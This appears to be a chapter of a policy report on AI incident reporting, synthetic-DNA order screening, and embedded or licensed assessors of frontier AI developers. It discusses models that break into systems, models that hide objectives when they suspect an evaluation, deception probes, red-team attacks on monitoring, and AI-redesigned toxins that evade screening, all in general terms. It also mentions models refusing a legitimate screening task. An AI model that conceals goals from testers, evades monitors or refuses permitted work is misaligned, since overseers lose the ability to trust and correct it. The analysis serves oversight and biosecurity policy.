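Companies will disclose less in incident reports if they expect the reports to become public. California and New York both exempt these reports from public-records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that California's legislature and governor would see them instead, possibly without details that companies describe as trade secrets. The public gets an annual summary. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists California's first summary as due on 1 January 2027, and New York's will follow a year later.

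Secrecy also keeps out people who could help. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, employees of rival companies, academics and critics asked many of the questions that officials later needed answered. Some state laws restrict an agency from passing on what it learns about a company's internal use of its models, so a report about a national-security problem could stay in a state office that has no power to act on it. Moran's bill raises the opposite risk, that reports will leak, because it would have the Commerce secretary inform ten congressional leaders and committee heads of each one, within 48 hours in urgent cases.

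Developers may worry more about what the government will do with a report. Moran's bill would bar courts and agencies from using a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and governments from using the information to regulate that company. This would make honest reporting safer, and investigators could still establish liability from independent evidence.

The protection has a large exception, however, because any agency could still use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The reports would go to the Commerce Department, which ordered the June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a developer that reported a jailbreak could reasonably fear similar controls on its own model. The exception is hard to avoid, since reports of serious dangers would be of little use to a government that could not act on them. Clear limits on emergency orders,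 like those in the FRONTIER Act, would probably encourage more candour from developers than a broader promise of immunity.

### Too many reports or too few

A low reporting threshold could give a small office more reports than it can handle, and officials who read hundreds of trivial reports may miss a serious one. The size of this problem depends on what each report has to cover. If each of the 37 groups listed under Anthropic's September report had led to one filing, a few analysts could have handled them. A duty to report every banned account would produce far more filings, with much less information in each.

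A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for risks. If a risk assessment can trigger a report and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a developer can avoid reporting by testing badly or not at all. Arnold and Llerena recommend minimum testing requirements, along with periodic reports that combine less urgent events and can leave out names. A quarterly summary of ordinary misuse would let officials see trends without a separate filing for each case. Theft of a model's weights or an attack in progress would still require immediate notice.

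The evidence so far suggests that governments receive too few reports. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's models either. California's summary in January will include only critical safety incidents that the state has reviewed. It will omit the Hugging Face break-in unless officials have changed their view since August.

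## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Governments learn of misuse from incident reports after it has begun. In biology there is often one more chance to prevent harm, because an AI model can design a dangerous molecule but cannot make it. Someone who wants the molecule will usually need synthetic DNA, which companies make to order and ship to laboratories around the world. These companies can compare each order with known dangerous sequences, check the customer and refuse to ship.

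### From order to shipment

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, each represented by a letter, so a customer can order it by sending a string of letters. Many such strings are instructions for making a protein. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes the two checks that careful suppliers carry out, one on the sequence and one on the customer.

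1. Onboarding: the supplier checks a new customer's name against watchlists and confirms the person's institution, email domain and research purpose.
2. Sequence screening: software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", which are linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. In the usual method, described in *Beyond sequence similarity*, the software flags an order if its best match is a sequence of concern and otherwise clears it.
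3. Human review: a member of staff examines the flag. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group founded in 2009, adopted a rule that a person must assess the complete list of matches, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.
4. Follow-up: the supplier looks for publications or patents that explain the order, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval.
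5. Decision: the supplier ships the order, rejects it or asks for more documents.

Most customers never notice the screening, and their DNA arrives within days. Flagged orders are the expensive ones to screen. Acelas and colleagues cite estimates that, for gene-length orders, checking the sequence costs £0.10 on average and checking the customer £0.95. For a flagged order, the sequence check costs £0.53 and the customer check £73. If the two customer-check estimates describe the same mix of orders, suppliers flag at most about 1.3% of them.

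In the study's trial, a human screener's work on one flagged order cost $14.04, or about 16 minutes at the assumed wage. This excludes correspondence with the customer, which probably accounts for most of the delay. For example, a researcher may lose days finding an old approval letter. Unlike the 30-day review of AI models, this check has no deadline after which the product may go out regardless, so the supplier can hold the order until it is satisfied.

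AI can do much of the searching. The best model in the trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made the right choice on 90.2% of the graded checks, against 89.0% for two human experts, and cut the cost to $1.18 per customer, including a person's final decision. The trial used models from 2025, so current ones may do better. But all 41 customers were real researchers, so the trial did not test whether a model would notice an impostor. One co-author also works for a company that sells screening software. The researchers had to leave out several models, including GPT-5, because the models' biosecurity safeguards often made them refuse the screening task.

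### The redesigned proteins

Sequence screening depends on resemblance, so it works well against a copy of a natural toxin, but AI tools can now design proteins that look different from any natural one and might have the same function. A team led by Microsoft tested how much this matters and published the results in *Science* on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues).

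Researchers generated 76,080 redesigned sequences (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity*, 2025) from 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum neurotoxin (Science News, *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*), and ran them through four screening tools. The tools flagged nearly all of the proteins in their natural form but missed thousands of the redesigned versions. The tools' performance varied, and "not all" of them could detect such sequences reliably, according to a preprint of the study, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

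After the developers updated their tools, the average detection rate was 97%, counting only the redesigned proteins that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. A buyer could try more than once to get past the tools, although each flagged order would give the supplier another reason to look into the customer.

Nobody made the redesigned toxins, so the study does not establish how many would be harmful. A later laboratory experiment used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, infer from it that the design tools tested may not yet be good enough to produce a protein that both works and escapes an updated screen. However, they expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. Screening by predicted function would be the natural replacement, but no such system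 was ready for use in July 2026.

### Ten months of repair in private

The project began in the autumn of 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann redesigned ricin on a computer. Almost all the versions passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. Horvitz's team took an early paper to a workshop that October, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing it.

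Instead, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team brought in developers of screening software and borrowed the procedure that computer emergency response teams use for unfixed software flaws. It had already gone to the chief executives and chief scientists of two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The hardest question was whom to tell, and the group decided to include people who could have repeated the experiment within a few hours anyway. Jake Beal, who worked on the repair at the research company RTX BBN Technologies, saw "no point in trying to erect a door behind them".

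The repair took ten months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, and suppliers around the world received the patch. About two years passed between the first tests and publication, far longer than the CERT Coordination Center's usual 45 days for software flaws. The longer delay seems justified because there was no sign that anyone was exploiting the weakness and only a few developers had to write the fix. Microsoft does not say how many suppliers installed the patch, which has no effect at suppliers that do not screen orders.

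The published paper leaves out the most sensitive material. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds this material, and researchers have to apply for access and explain what they want it for. Wittmann and colleagues used the same arrangement for their 2026 follow-up. This keeps hard-to-detect toxin designs off the internet while letting other specialists check the work, but most readers have to trust the results.

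### The rules in late 2026

American screening was voluntary for most of its history. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it from the first industry software, through government guidance in 2010 and 2023, to a requirement tied to federal research money. President Trump overturned that requirement in 2025 and ordered a replacement.

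The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains that anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must:

- send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the US standards agency NIST has verified;
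- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep its records for at least eight years.

The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it will not be fully in force until October 2027.

Under the previous framework, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will now write the standards, verify the screeners, and covertly test both screeners and suppliers. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep the public list of suppliers in coordination with the agriculture department.

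A supplier that does not screen will lose its federally funded customers, but the policy does not stop it from selling to anyone else. Buyers face heavier penalties. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy does not cover companies and individuals who take no federal money. NTI wants Congress to combine two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier.

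Europe had no binding duty to screen customers by the summer of 2026. Acelas and colleagues wrote that July that no jurisdiction explicitly required it, although anti-terrorism laws created some implicit obligations. The EU's Biotech Act, still a draft at that point, could introduce such a duty. The British government published screening guidance in October 2024, but it is voluntary, and British suppliers face no penalty for ignoring it.

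### Two tests of compliance

In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter ordered a short, harmless piece of the smallpox genome under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The episode embarrassed the industry, and within months several suppliers formed a consortium to agree on common practices.

Nearly two decades later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a larger test. With the FBI's approval, they ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers. Epstein and colleagues report that 36 filled the order. The industry disputed what this showed, and a delivery does not prove that a supplier skipped screening. The supplier may have flagged the sequence, looked up the customer and found a respectable organisation. But if 36 of 38 suppliers can be satisfied that easily, the customer check does little to stop someone with a plausible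 affiliation.

The screening tools themselves have done better. NIST sent developers a set of sequences without saying which were dangerous. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues' *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (2025) reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly. These results are not fully comparable with the MIT test, because NIST used standard sequences and the MIT team was trying to get past the checks. Even so, the two results suggest that the quality of the software is a smaller problem than how suppliers use it.

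### Delay, cost and the small supplier

Delays mainly affect people whose work most resembles a threat. A laboratory developing a vaccine has to order parts of the pathogen, so its orders will repeatedly trigger follow-up checks. Screening tools also flag harmless genes simply because they come from a regulated organism. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a 2024 survey of possible improvements, lists encouraging customers to disclose their purpose in advance, which would allow some of the checking to happen before anyone is waiting for the DNA.

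Screening costs vary widely between suppliers. At the average rates, a supplier that handles 10,000 gene-length orders a year would spend about £10,500 on both checks. If it specialised in supplying vaccine laboratories and had to follow up 10% of its orders, the customer checks alone would cost about £73,000. A small supplier also has to pay for record-keeping and trained staff, whatever its sales.

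In 2009 two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed comparing orders automatically with a fixed list, with no human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper but less thorough, and they withdrew the proposal within months after criticism. Suppliers are still under pressure to cut screening costs because one that skips the checks can undercut one that carries them out, as the new policy's preamble acknowledges.

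### Split orders, foreign suppliers and benchtop machines

A customer can also divide a suspicious order among several suppliers, each of which sees only part of it. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomes the new rules but regards this as a gap (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of *Science*'s report on the policy). Wittmann and colleagues tested the four updated tools on fragments of the redesigned proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as the policy's 50-nucleotide minimum. Of the other two, one missed too many fragments and the other raised too many false alarms, but upgraded versions of both performed better.

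Better screening tools help only if each piece of DNA is recognisable. Otherwise, somebody has to compare orders across suppliers. The geneticist George Church proposed a clearinghouse for this in 2004, but it still does not exist. Under the new policy, screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, which could connect suspicious orders from different suppliers, but only if they were flagged. Epstein and colleagues point out that buying short pieces is only the first step in a complicated process, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

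Buying abroad is a simpler way around the American rules, which apply only in the United States, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out. The size of the American market may partly make up for this limit. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that access to that market could lead foreign suppliers to screen without a treaty. That should work for a large Asian or European supplier with American university customers, but a supplier with only local customers would have no reason to change.

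Benchtop synthesisers make DNA in the customer's laboratory, which removes the supplier from the process. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is a strong control on new machines, but it does not apply to the many already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs for these machines, but does not require it.

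### How much to reveal

Like the government's tests of AI models, NIST's test sequences must stay secret so that developers cannot prepare for them. Its covert orders must also be hard to recognise, or suppliers would handle them more carefully than usual. The results are sensitive too, because a table of failures by supplier would show an attacker which suppliers to order from.

Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, sets four targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify sequences of concern in realistic covert tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. The fourth target is "strategic ambiguity", meaning that bad actors should not be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

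The public list of Adherent Suppliers works against that last target, because anyone can see which suppliers are missing from it. At first a supplier's absence will reveal little, since many careful suppliers will still be waiting for verification. After a few years, it will be a better clue that the supplier doesn't screen. The list is probably still worth publishing, because researchers can't follow a rule about approved suppliers without knowing who they are. A law that covers all suppliers would leave fewer names off the list, which is a good argument for passing one. NIST could also publish overall pass rates and keep each supplier's detailed results confidential.

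### What a certificate would solve

The American policy combines two certificates. NIST verifies the screening tool, and the supplier qualifies for the list by using a verified tool and meeting the other conditions.

| Problem | Certificate for the tool | Certificate for the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| The tool misses dangerous sequences | Solves it for the kinds of sequence in the test | Helps only by requiring a good tool |
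| The supplier ignores flags or barely checks customers | No help | Solves much of it, if the certifier places covert orders |
| Rivals save money by not screening | No help | Helps where buyers must use certified suppliers |
| Customers split their orders | Helps if the test includes short pieces | Little help unless suppliers or officials compare orders |
| Customers buy abroad | No help | Helps with foreign suppliers that want American customers |
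| Older benchtop machines | No help | No help |
| Legitimate research waits | Helps if the test penalises false alarms | No help, and may add paperwork |

Given the MIT result, certifying suppliers is more valuable than certifying screening tools, provided that the supplier's certificate is based on covert test orders and not just on documents. A certified tool would have changed little in that test if the supplier approved customers without properly checking them. Certifying a tool is cheaper, though, and one verified tool can serve many small suppliers that couldn't build their own.

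Either certificate could become outdated quickly. The four tools in the *Science* study were in commercial use when the team found the gap, and a certificate based only on natural sequences would not have revealed it. In September 2025 researchers published the first working virus genomes written entirely by AI, for a virus that infects bacteria. Existing tools could still recognise these genomes, as *ADAPT*, a 2026 proposal for detecting AI-enabled biological threats, notes, but the tools had not been designed with such genomes in mind. A verified tool should therefore have to pass a new test that includes AI-designed sequences whenever design methods change substantially.

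The policy requires a review of its text at least every four years, which is far too slow for this purpose, so retesting will depend on NIST. The agency has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences and test everyone within a year, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy of Stanford University considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but is unsure whether the money will come.

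## Independent assessors and private certifiers

Under the new DNA policy, a government agency will test suppliers and their screening tools, but AI developers face no comparable government testing. Outside assessors have worked inside Anthropic since August 2026, and OpenAI announced four similar agreements in November, but both companies chose their assessors and negotiated the terms. Several American proposals would have licensed auditors or a government examiner assess developers instead.

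### Why the assessors moved inside

Until recently, outside testers usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Other risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders never see if they test only the model. The 30-day government review has the same limitations.

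In September, after the break-in, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

### METR at Anthropic

Six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that their access resembles that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into those categories. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish.

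On 5 November METR published the main result so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about 15 interviews.

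Outsiders can't narrow that range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said the information could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to explain which conclusions depended on them. When British MPs asked for the full report, White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused but acknowledged in a letter of 4 December that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

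Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR saw the evidence and has no model to sell, but it still gives less assurance than a result that a second laboratory could repeat.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after that date. It has no power to order a delay or a further test, so Anthropic decides how to respond.

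METR's blog lists a three-week exercise in which a staff member attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In May, METR (2026) issued two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

Anthropic compares METR's staff with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. But a bank examiner answers to a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business, and the bank cannot end the examination. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority seems to defeat the banking comparison,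 but it does not make METR's findings wrong, and METR did publish an unwelcome one.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors with separate tasks. The table adds terms from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

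| Assessor | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; selected models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring records, approved researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
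| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
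| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training by analysing models' internal workings | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

Transluce will see at least one internal-only model but is not allowed to publish results about it. This restriction is awkward because internal models are a main reason for putting assessors inside the company. The full, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will see them all. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, but its terms do not require the committee to act on a bad result.

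Staff interviews come with a different restriction. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem free to speak to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce writes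 that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The four assessments also cover only how OpenAI's models behave during training and internal use. That is relevant to incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, but none of the assessors has the task of finding out whether a paying customer could get a model's help with a cyberattack or a pathogen.

### Licensed auditors or a government examiner

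*Check Before Launch* (Mike Sexton, 2026), a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, proposes compulsory vetting of all frontier models before public release. A model that failed could not be sold. Decisions would have a time limit and be reversible where possible, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get a model before everyone else.

CAISI, which already tests models that companies volunteer, is one candidate for this work. Sexton considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic testing and would raise it to at least $100 million a year. CAISI could draw on classified intelligence more easily than a private auditor. But Sexton worries that a government agency might take years to make decisions, and that a White House could use the power to punish companies it disliked.

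The other candidate is an independent verification organisation, a private company that the government licenses to check developers' safety claims and procedures. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan included such audits in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released on 4 June 2026, and again in the FRONTIER Act. The developer would pay the auditor. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

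Sexton points out that neither text requires anyone to decide before launch whether a model is safe enough to release. Auditors would examine companies and report concerns, but a politician would keep the power to stop a model. This makes the audits a weaker check than "verification" suggests, though it also keeps private firms from deciding which products their clients' rivals may sell.

Sexton's scheme amounts to a veto, because a model that failed its examination would stay off the market. He denies wanting to give the government a standing veto and says it already has one in practice. His scheme would change the form of that veto by telling companies the rules beforehand and requiring the examiner to decide on time.

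Mingyan Liu's article for the Federation of American Scientists covers a narrower subject, the classified NSA benchmark. The NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and judges which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as third-party assessors. They already have secure facilities and defence contracts, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money.

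They do depend on the defence establishment's money, and the NSA belongs to the Pentagon. Such a centre could report a flawed test question without much fear, but it might hesitate to tell an important sponsor that the whole benchmark was unsound. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time. Even one week would be a large share of a 30-day window, so it would be better to check the benchmark between reviews.

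The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to make developers protect their models against theft and tampering. It examines seven American security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health care.

| Model | Who takes part | Who checks | Strongest sanction | RAND's rating for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
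| Government standards | Every high-risk developer, by law | Government inspectors and penetration testers, with audits | Suspension of operations | High |
| Approval for federal use | Companies that want federal customers | A third-party assessor, then a federal office | Loss of approval | Medium |
| Industry certification | Volunteers | A third-party auditor, then an industry committee | Public loss of the certificate | Medium-low |
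| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | No common check | None | Low |

The ranking reverses for the burden on industry, which is heaviest under government standards. RAND expects an industry scheme to set softer rules, because strict ones would drive volunteers away. But companies may more sincerely follow rules they helped to write, and they know what is technically feasible. The embedded assessments are closest to the last row, except that outsiders look at some of the evidence and publish what they can.

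In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone is ready to audit the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would undermine human control. If Cotra is right, auditors licensed now would issue certificates before people had agreed on what they should certify. The objection is weaker for security against theft, where inspectors can work from established standards.

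### FedRAMP as a precedent

RAND's second model extends FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which has approved cloud services for American agencies since 2011. In the traditional procedure, the provider describes how it meets hundreds of security requirements, then hires and pays an accredited assessor to test whether it does. A federal agency that wants the service then accepts the remaining risk. Finally, the FedRAMP office reviews the file so that other agencies can rely on it, a step that Liu's proposal copies.

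All this commonly took a year or more. The General Services Administration, which runs the programme, said in 2025 that the final review alone had once taken over a year and now took about five weeks. That figure, like the FDA's "hours or days", excludes the applicant's preparation.

In March 2025 the agency announced a faster route called 20x. In its first pilot, for low-risk services, providers no longer had to find an agency to sponsor them, which small companies had found difficult. The programme aimed to replace written explanations with automated checks for over 80% of its requirements. For example, instead of writing a page about how it encrypts data, a provider would supply machine-readable proof that encryption is switched on, and software could repeat the check every day. The programme granted its first approvals within months.

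20x uses evidence that a computer can read and recheck, so certificates can be issued faster and kept more current. This works for encryption, access rights and the other settings of an AI company's computers, but not for checking whether a model will help a stranger write an exploit, because no setting in the model shows that.

An automated check can also confirm that an alarm is on without showing that anyone responds to it. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, although Microsoft had held FedRAMP approvals for years. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, called the intrusion preventable and recommended special reviews of approved services after serious incidents.

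For dual-use AI, the larger gap is that FedRAMP only assesses whether a service protects its customers' data. A chatbot could pass every check and still help a customer break into somebody else's network.

### What a clean test record proves

Most outside testing of models is behavioural, meaning that the tester gives the model tasks and examines its answers. Pratinav Seth and Vinay Kumar Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) that this evidence cannot support some claims that laws now rely on, such as the absence of hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same results as a model without one.

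Their argument applies to some claims more than others. If a model breaks into a test network, that proves it can. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may have held back, or the tester may have used poor tools. A result above the NSA's threshold is therefore more informative than one below it. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for narrow limits on ability, bias and robustness.

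A model can hide something from a test only if it suspects a test, and current models often do. UK AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model has a harmful tendency, suspects a test with probability *a* and then always behaves well. When it suspects nothing, the tendency shows with probability *d*. After *n* independent tests,

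chance of a clean record = (1 − (1 − *a*)*d*)^*n*.

In the table, *d* is one half and *n* is 100. Two further assumptions are that the examiner began with a 10% suspicion that the model had the tendency, and that a model without the tendency always passes.

| How often the model suspects a test | Chance that a harmful model passes all 100 tests | Examiner's suspicion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Practically zero | Practically zero |
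| 96% of the time | 13% | 1.5% |
| 99.9% of the time | 95% | 9.6% |

An examiner can still learn something useful from a hundred tests at 96%, but almost nothing at 99.9%. The tests also have to be independent, which real tests seldom are. If a model recognises a feature that all the tests share, such as an artificial file name, the other ninety-nine add nothing to what the examiner learned from the first.

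UK AISI's figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 concealed anything. A model may consider the possibility of a test, reject it and behave as usual. It may also suspect tests during ordinary work, in which case it would behave well with customers too. Learning which of these happens requires comparing the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, but an outside tester with a few weeks before launch can see only the tests.

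The legal half of Seth and Sankarapu's argument is weaker. They examined 21 laws and other instruments but checked only four against the original legal text, and they acknowledge that some of their classifications are judgement calls. They also concede that a company may satisfy a law such as California's SB 53 through its own statements and documents. Legislators may have wanted only disclosure, without expecting proof. In that case, the danger is that the public will read a compliant document as evidence that the model is safe.

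### Deeper access, later checks and narrower claims

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. Developers already use probes to detect cyber misuse, and probes can also be used to look for deception. In research that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of strategically deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers who ran those tests had access to the model's weights and internal activity, which outside verifiers do not have under current laws.

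Their proposed pilot would test a specific claim, for example that a model reliably refuses detailed help with making a biological weapon. The developer would supply three kinds of evidence besides ordinary refusal rates:

- a probe that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a request falls under the claim;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the refusals;
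- a comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An outside verifier would repeat each step in a sealed computing environment that keeps the weights secret, apply thresholds set in advance, and publish the result, pass or fail. Seth and Sankarapu suggest that by 2028 such an audit could take 72 hours and produce a machine-readable certificate.

This would be a strong form of fast-track certification, but it is not available for the models that matter most. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller versions of the disabling experiments could run securely today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For models above roughly 400 billion, the full procedure is still a goal. They also take seriously the objection that a probe may give repeatable results without measuring the right thing, and that developers might train a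 model to score well on it. Requiring three kinds of evidence makes this harder, but not impossible.

Another reply is to test the controls around a model instead of relying on its good intentions. METR did this in a three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring. If the monitors catch harmful actions even when a model tries to evade them, it matters less whether the model was honest in its tests. This holds only while the monitors cover everywhere the model runs.

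Checking models during real use avoids part of the problem with artificial tests. One of the claims Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and the evidence for this is in records of ordinary work. A certifier could similarly give a model a provisional certificate and examine a sample of customers' sessions a month later. Customers would lose privacy in the same way they do with misuse detection, and the check would come too late to prevent any harm in the first month.

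The easiest improvement is to certify narrower claims. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or refute each one. A certificate might then state that version 3 of a model, with a named filter and set of tools, refused 98% of requests for working exploits in a specified test on 1 December. A hospital could use that statement without mistaking it for a promise that the model is safe. But narrow certificates don't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and under present law the developer makes that judgment.

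### Who pays, and who chooses

METR took no payment from Anthropic, which supplied free use of its models for the work. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Working unpaid removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but each assessor still needs the company's permission to return, and an assessor whose reputation depends on its access has a reason to protect that access.

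Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its assignment looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. OpenAI's protocols include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which are useful when an assessor's staff might later want to work for the company they assess.

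Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can greatly affect the accuracy of their reports. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors falsely reported far fewer factories as compliant, and the factories cut their pollution.

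Rechecking is harder with AI, because a second auditor would need the same sensitive access. The other two reforms would suit independent verification organisations well. Developers could pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and the licensing body could assign the auditors. Companies could then no longer pick a firm that knows their technology, which is one of the arguments for private auditors, but a lottery among qualified firms would keep most of that benefit.

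When developers choose their own auditors, the system can be lenient even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain unsafe model, independently of the others. A developer that tries five auditors and shows only the best result has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of getting an approval. Auditors who want repeat business then have a reason to approve. Requiring developers to disclose every audit they begin would remove most of the advantage of shopping around.

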